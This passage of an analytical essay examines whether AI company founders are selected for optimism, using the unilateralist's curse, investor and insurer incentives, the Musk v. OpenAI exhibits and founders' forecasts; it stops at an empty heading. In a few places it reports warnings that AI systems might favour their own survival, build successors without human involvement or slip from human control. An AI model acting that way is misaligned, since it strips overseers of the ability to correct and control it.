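Suppose building is a mistake, with a true value of −1, and developers' errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single developer builds only if their error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. In a group of five, the chance that all hold back is 0.841^5, or 42%, so the chance that at least one builds is 58%. With ten developers, it is 82%.

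The most optimistic of the five overestimates the value by 1.16 standard deviations on average, and so values a project that is really worth −1 at about +0.16. The other four may all see that it is harmful, but that doesn't stop it.

Nobody in this example is selfish or biased towards optimism. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, treats optimism bias as a separate problem that adds to the risk. If every developer's estimate were also half a standard deviation too high, the chance that at least one of the five developers builds the system would rise from 58% to 84%.

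In principle, a founder's forecasts on other topics could show whether they are optimistic by temperament or happened to make a hopeful error about AI. A temperamental optimist should also be too hopeful about things such as product launches and rivals' progress, while a founder who made a one-off error should be about as accurate as anyone else on those questions.

### When developers make the same mistakes

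The example assumes that developers' errors are independent. But AI developers read much of the same research and test similar systems, so if one of them underestimates a danger, the others probably do too. Bostrom and his co-authors acknowledge in the 2013 version that people in real cases are likely to have overlapping information. The table shows how the results of the worked example change as the errors become more correlated.

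| Correlation between developers' errors | Chance that at least one of five builds | Chance that at least one of ten builds | Average error of the most hopeful of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 82% | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 54% | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 30% | 37% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 0 |

When developers' estimates are correlated, the most optimistic developer is less of an outlier. At a correlation of 1, five developers always agree, so the chance that at least one of them builds is no higher than it would be with a single developer, though all five make the same mistakes.

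Replacing the most hopeful developer helps less when the developers' errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, replacing the most hopeful of the five with someone who would never build cuts the chance that anyone builds from 58% to 18%. At a correlation of 0.8, it cuts the chance only from 30% to 20%, because if one developer has misjudged the project, another probably has too.

### Whether the curse fits AI

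The unilateralist's curse is most convincing when one person acts and everyone else holds back, as with Austin and his rabbits. But AI has several frontier developers. In the worked example, the chance that at least three of the five build is 3% if their errors are independent and 14% if the correlation is 0.8. So if building AI is a mistake, most of the companies probably share the error, and one unusually hopeful founder explains the whole field poorly.

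The number of potential developers also matters. In the example, if a hundred groups could build frontier AI, about 16 would do so even if their errors were independent. Far more than a hundred people could have tried to start an AI company, but few organisations can pay for the computing, so it is hard to say what number belongs in the formula.

Bostrom and colleagues also assume that a project's value doesn't depend on who undertakes it, but Amodei thinks that the danger of AI does depend on who builds it. He could believe that the world would be better off if nobody built powerful AI and still conclude that Anthropic should build it, given that others will. A developer who reasons this way can also be wrong about what others will do. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first kept quiet. When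 war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

The curse does harm only if building is a mistake. If the true value in the example were +1, a single developer would build 84% of the time, and at least one of five almost certainly would. Having many independent developers would then protect against excessive caution. So we can't conclude that a field shouldn't exist just because the most hopeful people lead it.

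*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who acted alone have usually done good, citing examples such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. It says that people who want to stop a project should argue from the specific harm it would do. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have opposed, but say the successes may be easier to remember than the failures. In the 2013 version of their paper, they also suggest that the whole history of innovation may be a single large bet that happened to pay off. If so, past successes are weaker evidence about the next technology than they seem.

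Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that the curse matters less where society expects individuals to be too hopeful and catches their mistakes later, as it often does. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests check whether it is dangerous. Similarly, the curse gives an entrepreneur reason to think the business will probably fail, but it doesn't show that society would be better off if fewer people tried. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where such safeguards are weak or missing. He gave future AI, though not the AI of 2016, as an example of all three.

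### Selection by investors

A founder who wants to train a frontier model needs a great deal of money, so investors also help decide who leads the field. Venture capitalists look for self-confidence in founders, among other things, according to Hogarth and Karelaia. They cite a 1987 study by Khan in which the founder's "desire for success" influenced investors' judgements most, although founders with a stronger desire for success did worse. Competence in the field had no significant influence on those judgements.

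Investors can be overconfident too. Hogarth and Karelaia also cite Zacharakis and Shepherd, who studied 51 venture capitalists in Silicon Valley and found that 96% overestimated how well they could predict which ventures would succeed. The more overconfident investors made less accurate decisions. Even if investors were unbiased, a founder who can approach many of them needs to persuade only the most hopeful, so the winner's curse applies to funding as well.

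Selection continues after a company raises money. Trout argues that an AI start-up that stops growing risks losing its backers, and would then probably have to close or sell to owners willing to expand more aggressively. A cautious founder could therefore lose the company without changing their mind about the danger.

This evidence is mostly about confidence in commercial success. A founder can have that without being confident about safety, and investors may not ask about safety at all. Selection by venture capital also can't explain why Google and Meta build frontier models, since both can fund them with profits from other businesses.

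### Pooling judgements and deferring to others

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity," under which people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, enough to cancel out the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to do this.

The simplest remedy is to share evidence and reasoning. If the five developers in the worked example averaged their estimates, they would wrongly build about 1% of the time. But sharing takes time, some information is dangerous to spread, and people often disagree even after seeing the same evidence. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their results secret. Trout adds that competing AI companies would have to build trust in one another and avoid breaking antitrust law.

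Developers can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone, as a careful bidder does by offering less than an oil field seems to be worth. Each developer asks what the project is likely to be worth if everyone else has judged it more harshly. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if good and bad projects are equally common and developers' errors are about as large as the differences between projects, each of four developers should build only when their estimate is above 1. In their example, this would cut the chance that at least one of the four builds a harmful project from 50% to 9%, and a project with a true value of 1 would still go ahead 94% of the time. But developers must know roughly how many others there are and how far their errors overlap, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage the calculation.

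The remaining option is to let someone else decide, such as a government or a majority of those who could act. Developers can still believe the decision is wrong, as long as they respect it. American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until participants at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines. In the worked example, a majority vote among five developers would wrongly approve the project 3% of the time.

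Pooling and voting are much less effective when developers make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the estimates or taking a vote cuts the chance of building from 30% to about 14%. A commenter on the LessWrong essay similarly argues that if most people got their opinion from the same guru, their agreement adds little to what the guru thought. The commenter wants people to form their own views of the world but combine many views before they act.

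It is also unclear who should vote. A vote among those able to carry out a project may leave out many of its opponents, who never acquired the means because they thought it was a bad idea. For example, a vote among today's AI companies would exclude people who decided against starting one because they thought it too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone a project would affect, or to everyone competent to judge it, but don't settle the question. They also ask whether to give a vote to someone who intends to go ahead whatever the result.

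Conformity also has drawbacks. The LessWrong essay argues that because people already face strong pressure to conform, a rule against acting alone would slow progress in most fields. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and his co-authors worry that the principle would help already powerful groups, such as a cartel of mafia bosses, to coordinate. Critics of the AI companies could raise the same worry about an agreement among those companies, since companies able to agree on caution could also agree to keep prices high or shut out newcomers.

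### Insurers as a check on optimism

Trout wants the law to require catastrophe insurance, which would make insurers, who have money at stake, put a price on the danger. An overconfident developer can ignore a critic more easily than a large premium. Insurers also have experience that AI companies lack, because they price rare disasters repeatedly and go out of business if they keep getting the prices wrong. According to Trout, they have learned to charge more when a risk is uncertain, which protects them from the winner's curse.

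If several insurers compete, the curse would move from the developers to their insurers, because a developer can buy from whichever insurer charges least, which will often be the one that most underestimates the danger. Trout recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. In the worked example, leaving the decision to one judge who is no better than the developers would cut the chance of building from 58% to 16%, because the project would need that judge's approval rather than just the approval of the most hopeful of five developers.

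Trout's model is the American nuclear industry. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, nuclear operators set up a mutual insurer and a body that inspects their plants. Operators must belong to that body to buy the mutual's insurance, and its inspections affect their premiums. Because a mutual's customers can vote for its board, Trout thinks a mutual is as close as competing AI companies are likely to get to voting on one another's behaviour.

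One objection is that American operators already had liability insurance when the accident happened. Trout replies that nobody can know how many accidents there would have been without it, and that mutuals are generally better at preventing losses than investor-owned insurers. Insurance can also make customers less careful, because the insurer pays for part of the damage.

The most serious problem is pricing, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to work from. Trout expects that without government intervention they would refuse to cover such catastrophes, exclude most of the danger, or charge more than 10% of the maximum payout, compared with 0.5% or less for typical cyberattack insurance. In Trout's case studies, insurers priced risks fairly well when they knew what they were uncertain about, but not when they hadn't thought of the danger, as with the September 11 attacks. Trout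 answers that markets and governments didn't foresee those attacks either.

Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. A premium based on that figure could make developers more careful about accidents that cause billions of dollars in damage. But a disaster that killed most people might leave nobody to make a claim, and the premium would reflect very little of the harm.

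## What the founders of AI companies have said about the risk, in public and in private

Selection may have brought unusually hopeful people to the top of the AI companies, but models of selection can't establish what those people believe about the danger. The founders have talked about it for years, some since before they had a company to promote. Lawyers in a court case between OpenAI's founders have also made many of the founders' private messages public, so we can compare some of what they said publicly with what they told one another.

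### Sam Altman

Ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman (2015), in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a machine was more likely to wipe people out because they were using resources it needed for some unrelated goal than because it was evil. He ranked it above an engineered virus, which he considered more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone.

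That June, on stage at a conference run by Airbnb, he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. Critics have quoted the line ever since. In *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, Shin (2023) treats it as at least partly a joke, and the longer version of the quote in TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* includes the words "sort of". Taken literally, the line would put the chance of the end of the world above 50%, which is hard to reconcile with his post of four months earlier. But he took the subject seriously enough to say at the same event that he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research if he were President Obama. Galef (2015) pointed out in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* that this was about ten thousand times the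 grant programme of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

As head of OpenAI, Altman continued to warn about the risk for a while. In May 2023 he asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation that would reduce the risk of AI overpowering humanity, according to Kelly's CNN report, *Sam Altman warns AI could kill us all*. He then became more optimistic. In an interview shortly before OpenAI's board briefly dismissed him that November, he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* didn't mention extinction. Discussing the race between AI companies on a podcast in July 2025, he argued that if OpenAI didn't move quickly, someone else would, and the people most mindful of AI's effects on society could lose their say over it, according to Fortune (2025).

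In November 2026, Altman again warned of the risk, telling the *New York Times* that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*. Twelve days later, in their essay for OpenAI, he and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes another passage, where they accept that even a perfectly aligned AI might be uncontrollable if it were far beyond human understanding. If so, a company could solve alignment and still build something dangerous, which weakens the case for letting the most careful company go first.

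### Elon Musk

Musk posted on Twitter in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In November 2015 he wrote privately to Altman that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "then action should follow belief". He acted on this by helping to found OpenAI, whose board he left in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training more powerful models, and in July he announced xAI. In 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10% or 20%, adding that the good outcomes probably outweighed the bad.

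*Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Elon Musk's explanation from June 2025 of why he joined the race to build AI. He had dragged his feet because he didn't "want to make Terminator real", but concluded that it was happening whether he joined in or not. He could be "a spectator or a participant", and he preferred to participate. He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

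Little of this depends on overconfidence. Someone can believe that AI is coming anyway and still judge the danger accurately, and wanting to be there to see it is a preference. But the fact that AI is coming anyway justifies Musk's joining in only if his doing so makes no difference to the danger, and he has spent much of the past decade saying that it matters a lot who builds AI.

### Ilya Sutskever, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis

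Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. In a film the *Guardian* released in 2023, using interviews recorded years earlier, he warned that unless the makers of the first AGIs program them correctly, natural selection will favour systems that put their own survival first. In July 2023 he and his colleague Jan Leike wrote on OpenAI's website that they had no solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. They started a team that aimed to find one within four years.

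In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, about a year after he co-founded DeepMind, Legg put the risk at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Hassabis has declined to give a figure. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that a number would imply more precision than anyone has, but that the risk was "definitely non-zero". Neither answer is overprecise, whether or not the two men underrate the danger.

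### Dario Amodei

Amodei's best-known figure comes from a 2023 podcast, where he put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. The figure covers several dangers, including models that go wrong by themselves, people or countries that misuse them, and conflicts that they provoke, so it is not his estimate of extinction or of AI escaping human control. He added that it left a 75% to 90% chance that everything "goes fine", as if no outcome lay between catastrophe and success. Soares and Yudkowsky call this scope neglect, a failure to react more strongly to a larger harm.

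In October 2024 Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay about how good the future could be, partly to answer his reputation as a pessimist. A year later he put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%. In his November 2026 essay he argued that the right choices could make the risks very small. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that he also wanted a "speed limit" on AI development, because he feared that AI systems might soon build more powerful versions of themselves without human involvement.

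A 25% risk overall and a very small risk given the right choices can both be true, but together they imply a high risk if people choose badly. Suppose that the risk is about zero if people make the right choices and *r* if they don't, and that *q* is the chance that they make the right ones. The overall risk is then:

(1 − *q*) × *r*.

If the overall chance of disaster is 25% and only bad choices lead to it, then a 50% chance of good choices means that bad ones lead to disaster half the time. If the chance of good choices is 70%, bad ones lead to disaster 83% of the time. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to want careful people in charge, and a lot depends on whether he is right that he is one of them.

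The table gives the event that each leader was talking about.

| Speaker | Year | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Altman | 2015 | "probably most likely" | The end of the world (partly a joke) |
| Amodei | 2023 | 10% to 25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, including from misuse and conflict |
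| Musk | 2024 | 10% or 20% | AI ends humanity |
| Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Hassabis | 2025 | "definitely non-zero" | AI catastrophe, not further defined |

### Leaders who dismiss the danger

Heads of the largest technology companies have mostly dismissed the risk. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the maker of most of the chips used to train large models, told a *New Yorker* reporter the same year that AI was no different from a microwave oven: "I know how it works, so there's nothing there."

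Zuckerberg has since shifted a little. When he announced in July 2025 that Meta was pursuing superintelligence, he wrote that it would raise "novel safety concerns".

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accepts that AI might replace humanity and doesn't much mind. In an account that Soares and Yudkowsky quote, Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk has said that OpenAI exists because of his arguments with Page about safety.

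If the danger is real, the executives who dismiss it underrate it more than the founders who warn about it do. These executives' companies supply much of the money and hardware for frontier AI. None of the executives got their start by founding a company to build AGI, so their lack of worry can't be explained by the kind of person who founds one.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, claiming that they had enriched themselves and betrayed the charitable purpose for which he gave $38 million. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore did not rule on whether the founders broke their promises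 or on their motives. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

The exhibits are the best private evidence available, but they are a skewed sample. Lawyers chose them for a dispute about a charity and its money, and had little reason to include technical discussions of safety. The judge even stopped the AI researcher Stuart Russell from using the word "extinction" in front of the jury, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. Most of the emails are about OpenAI's early years, and there is nothing similar from inside Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

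In an email of 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if AI was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for someone other than Google to develop it first.

A month later Altman sent Musk a plan for a laboratory, one of the exhibits Field describes in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. Safety would be "a first-class requirement", and a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious, and Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. In October he suggested a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, with himself and Musk as its first two members.

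The dispute over control began after an OpenAI system beat a top player of the video game Dota 2 in August 2017. According to *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026), the win led the founders to discuss how to raise far more money for computing. They began to negotiate the creation of a for-profit company. Musk wanted control at the start, and one draft would have given him 51% of the shares and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11% each.

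On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that they had been careless about what control of AGI would mean for the world, because it had seemed too hubristic to think seriously about succeeding, and that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. Musk replied that he had had enough, and he left the board the following February.

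Brockman wrote in his journal at the time, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Local News Matters dates the entry to August, and Fortune (2026) dates it to September. He thought that a deal on Musk's terms would "nuke" both the other founders' freedom to choose and "the economics". In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit, he wrote that if they were converting it three months later "then it was a lie". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes that line from the judge's ruling.

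Brockman's stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion. He testified that his financial interests still come second to the company's mission, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. His journal shows that he wanted to be rich and that he knew an assurance he had given might prove false. Musk's lawyers picked the passages that hurt him most, so the journal doesn't show that he cared only about money.

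Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified at the trial that when he told Musk at a staff meeting that a race to build AGI was unsafe, Musk called him a "jackass". At the next meeting, colleagues gave Achiam a trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety", as Piedmont Exedra reports. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, presented it, according to Lopatto (2026).

Musk denied calling anyone a jackass, though he said he might have told someone in a friendly way not to be one. Achiam had reason to favour OpenAI because he owns millions of dollars of its shares, and the company's lawyers didn't put the trophy in evidence. If Achiam's account is right, Musk, who had publicly warned about AI, lost his temper when a junior researcher raised the danger of racing to build it. But the researcher's colleagues admired him for speaking up, which suggests that a reckless founder didn't shape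 everyone's attitude.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics including the science writer Philip Ball and the computer scientist Andrew Ng doubt the motives behind the warnings. Some think the warnings are a sales pitch, because saying that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. Others think they are lobbying for rules that would burden smaller rivals. Ng, who helped to start Google's deep learning research, said in 2023 that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI.

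The founders also worried about AI in private, which suggests that their public warnings were not only marketing. Altman raised the danger with Musk before they had a company or product to promote. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for emails in which OpenAI's leaders dismissed the danger, because his case was that they had abandoned a mission to make AI safe. The lawyers found Brockman's embarrassing note about the lie, but none of the exhibits that Field lists from the first days of the trial contains a founder privately dismissing the danger.

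The conduct of other companies also fits this reading poorly. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all gain when investors think AI is powerful, yet their leaders play down the danger. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a start-up competing with Google for staff and donations could gain from talk of danger even if Google would not. But Altman's warnings faded as OpenAI came closer to making money and had a growing need to impress investors.

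The theory that AI founders warn of risk to win rules that burden smaller rivals has trouble explaining the response to California's Senate Bill 1047. The 2024 bill would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models and largely spared small developers. Companies trying to burden their smaller rivals should have welcomed it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. They may have wanted a different kind of rule, or none that applied to them.

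The founders also thought about how their message would help them. In a June 2015 email, Altman suggested holding back a planned public letter on regulation until the lab was under way, when he could present it as something the new project had made him think about. Musk wrote that the "whole point" of announcing OpenAI was to attract talent. When a correspondent warned in January 2016 that making AI research open might be dangerous, Sutskever replied that they should share less as they came closer to building AGI, but that sharing everything was right for now, at least for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". So both men privately expected OpenAI to become less open than its name implied. The founders seem to have believed in the danger and also found it useful to talk about.

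### Whether leaders believe what they say

Soares and Yudkowsky suspect that some leaders accept the arguments for danger without feeling them. They point to what economist Bryan Caplan calls a "missing mood". Someone who expected everyone to die would show grief or horror, but Altman joked about great companies. They guess that in 2015, talking about the end of the world could win funding and respect from people who believed in the danger more sincerely.

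On this view, the founders' private messages should be full of ordinary business, with the end of the world as a premise whose implications nobody discusses. In many of the exhibits, the founders do discuss ordinary business, such as salaries, board seats, names for the laboratory and ownership. The best evidence is an email from nearly two years after OpenAI began, in which Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they hadn't seriously considered what would happen if they succeeded. They compared themselves to AI experts who don't worry about safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

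The danger that motivated the founders was mostly that the wrong person would control AGI. Brockman and Sutskever wrote of avoiding an "AGI dictatorship" under Musk or Hassabis. In 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, told him there was little chance of a good future unless someone slowed Hassabis down. A dictator needs an AI that obeys, so to fear this is to assume that someone can control the technology. Altman's 2015 post expressed a different worry.

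The exhibits can't show how much the founders discussed the other worry, because a lawsuit about ownership brings out emails on that subject. OpenAI employees were publishing technical research on safety during the same years. A lack of horror is also weak evidence that the founders doubted the danger. Few people can stay horrified for ten years, and doctors and soldiers joke about death without doubting that it happens.

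Soares and Yudkowsky give another reason for doubt: people at AI companies now say they must build AI before China does, but they didn't say so when OpenAI began. The emails only partly support this, because the argument was missing at the start but founders were using it in private within two years. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plans for AI and wrote that China would do "whatever it takes" to obtain their work. Brockman agreed and sketched a path from a non-profit to a for-profit and eventually a government project.

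Carelessness about safety when it requires a sacrifice would be a more direct sign that a leader's belief in the risk is shallow. Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by its safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). If she is right, he didn't treat the review as essential to preventing a disaster, though he may still have feared superintelligence and thought this particular model was harmless.

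### Safer with us, or a reasonable bet

A founder may sincerely fear AI and also wrongly believe that it is safer under his control. If so, his private messages should show great alarm about rivals and little doubt about himself. The OpenAI emails often fit this pattern. Musk described DeepMind's approach as "one-ring-to-rule-them-all", after the ring in Tolkien that corrupts whoever holds it. On the day OpenAI launched, he told its staff that they were badly outmatched but had "right on our side". Altman proposed that five people, including himself, decide what was good for the world.

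By September 2017, OpenAI's founders also distrusted one another. Musk feared Hassabis, while Brockman and Sutskever feared both Hassabis and Musk and weren't sure of Altman. Amodei later left OpenAI to start a company that he believed would be safer. Several of these people have led rival companies because they believed AI would be safer with them. If each believes he is the safest choice, at most one can be right, and the others are showing overplacement, which means overrating themselves relative to other people. If they only believe they are safer than average, most of them could be right.

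The founders' overplacement, or belief that they were better than others, seems to have been about character rather than competitive strength. In 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google at "0%. Not 1%" without a dramatic change, and in 2020 Altman wrote that OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind without many billions of dollars. This fits Moore and Healy's finding that people can be modest about how they compare with others on a hard task, and gives little support to the idea that founders think themselves better at everything.

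Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* quotes Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute. He doubts that love of humanity motivates the founders and says, "It's power." But a founder who wants power will write much the same emails as one who sincerely thinks he would use it best, and a founder can have both motives.

The kindest reading is that the founders were sincere and made a reasonable bet. If AI was coming anyway, adding a careful developer could have been the best option, and Amodei argues today that stopping alone would not work. If that reading is right, the founders' private reasoning should match what they said in public and include a serious attempt to test the bet. The reasoning does match, since Altman made the same argument about rivals in a May 2015 email and on a podcast ten years later. He therefore didn't invent it to excuse a company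 he already had.

It is harder to find evidence that the founders tested their reasoning. Altman dismissed the possibility of stopping AI in one sentence. I would expect people making a bet this large to ask whether a new laboratory would speed up the race. The January 2016 warning about openness gave them a chance to ask, and Sutskever answered it with one paragraph. They may have discussed the risk at greater length in meetings that left no record, or in emails the lawyers didn't need for the case.

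The founders tried to limit the power any one of them could hold. Brockman and Sutskever risked the deal to keep Musk from having absolute control, and Altman told Musk in 2018 that he didn't plan to take shares, so that he could focus on the best outcome for the world. OpenAI's non-profit board kept the power to dismiss the chief executive and used it in November 2023, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid", but he returned within days. By the time of the trial, according to Local News Matters, the non-profit's board and the board of the for-profit company it oversees had the same members, except for one.

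## How well AI leaders' forecasts have held up

Nobody can yet check the founders' estimates of catastrophe, but they have also predicted when AI would be able to do certain things, and some of those dates have passed. If the founders are overconfident in general, these forecasts should show it. A forecast counts here as "too early" if the event came after the predicted date or still hasn't happened, and "too late" if it came well before.

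### Amodei on AI-written code

On 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

The forecast failed for the software industry as a whole. Six months later, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found that companies were using more AI-generated code, but that it was nowhere near 90% of the code they produced. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave the forecast an F when The Information asked it for a grade.

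A more lenient test counts only the code at Anthropic. A little over seven months after the forecast, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that engineers merged into the company's shared codebase, though the share was near 90% on a few teams. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic would presumably have said 90% if Claude had reached that share, so the forecast was probably at least eight months too early even at the company whose chief executive made it.

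Redwood tried to measure the size of the error. It reads Amodei as giving about a 65% chance that AI would reach 90% of code within six months, which left 35% for what actually happened. The post estimates that its author's own forecast would have beaten his by "a little over 1 bit", meaning it would have given the real outcome slightly more than twice the probability, or somewhat over 70%. Although this comparison was made afterwards, when it is easier to look good, it still implies a modest error. Anyone who expected in early 2025 that AI's share of Anthropic's code would stay in single digits made a much larger one.

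Redwood may have been too cautious in guessing that even at 90%, engineers would get less than twice as much done. In March 2026, when the share was probably still below that, the median estimate among 130 members of Anthropic's research teams was about four times as much output. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, so the survey doesn't clearly favor either side.

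Amodei's reaction to his missed forecast is more worrying than the miss itself. In October 2025 he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and he limited this to "many teams" only when his interviewer pressed him. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). Four months later, the official figure was just over 80%. The Utah business owners in Yang and colleagues' study also remembered their forecasts as better than they were. Amodei also had a commercial reason to say he was right. Redwood points out that Anthropic's plan for managing the danger depends partly on people trusting what it reports about its models.

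Cherny's remark echoed one that Amodei had made at Davos that month. Amodei had also made a new forecast there, that AI might be six to twelve months from handling most software engineering, which means by January 2027 at the latest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests that this forecast will either narrowly come true or narrowly miss. By July 2026 OpenAI's coding agents were completing many research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but in more than half of the successful cases a human had to step in at least once.

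### Dates for AGI

Elon Musk's forecasts have done worse. In 2022 he thought AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and sceptics offered to bet $500,000 against it, according to Fortune (2022). He brought the date forward in an April 2024 interview, saying that AI smarter than the smartest human would come "probably next year, within two years", BusinessLIVE (2024) reported. At Davos in January 2026 he said it would arrive by the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest, according to PPC Land. This implied that it hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, and his main date had slipped by about a year in 21 months.

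He has also been overprecise. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him as saying in late 2024 that he was "100%" sure AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. A little over a year later, at Davos, he said "Probably by 2030 or 2031", allowing for a later date that his earlier forecast had ruled out.

Fortune's 2022 article also mentions the self-driving taxis that Musk had promised but not delivered. His optimistic deadlines aren't limited to AI, so they probably come from temperament, or from a habit of announcing dates that motivate staff and investors.

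Altman's AGI forecasts are harder to score because he keeps changing what counts as AGI. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" (Fortune, 2025). He later told *Forbes* that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but within days he called this a "spiritual" statement and said AGI would take many medium-sized breakthroughs (techyes, *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide for themselves (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

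If Brockman is right, Musk's original date of 2029 was too late, and so was Altman's prediction to Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive before the end of Donald Trump's presidency. If AGI has to match people across most mental work, both forecasts are still open, because OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The same systems can be judged either way depending on how AGI is defined, so these dates are weak evidence of anyone's calibration.

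Some much older forecasts have held up so far, though their target dates have not arrived. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human level around 2029, according to Fortune (2026). Legg has given a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 since 2009, according to Frontier Voices, a site that summarises what AI leaders have said. Because Legg stated a probability and has not changed it in seventeen years, it will be possible to hold him to it.

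### Forecasts that came true

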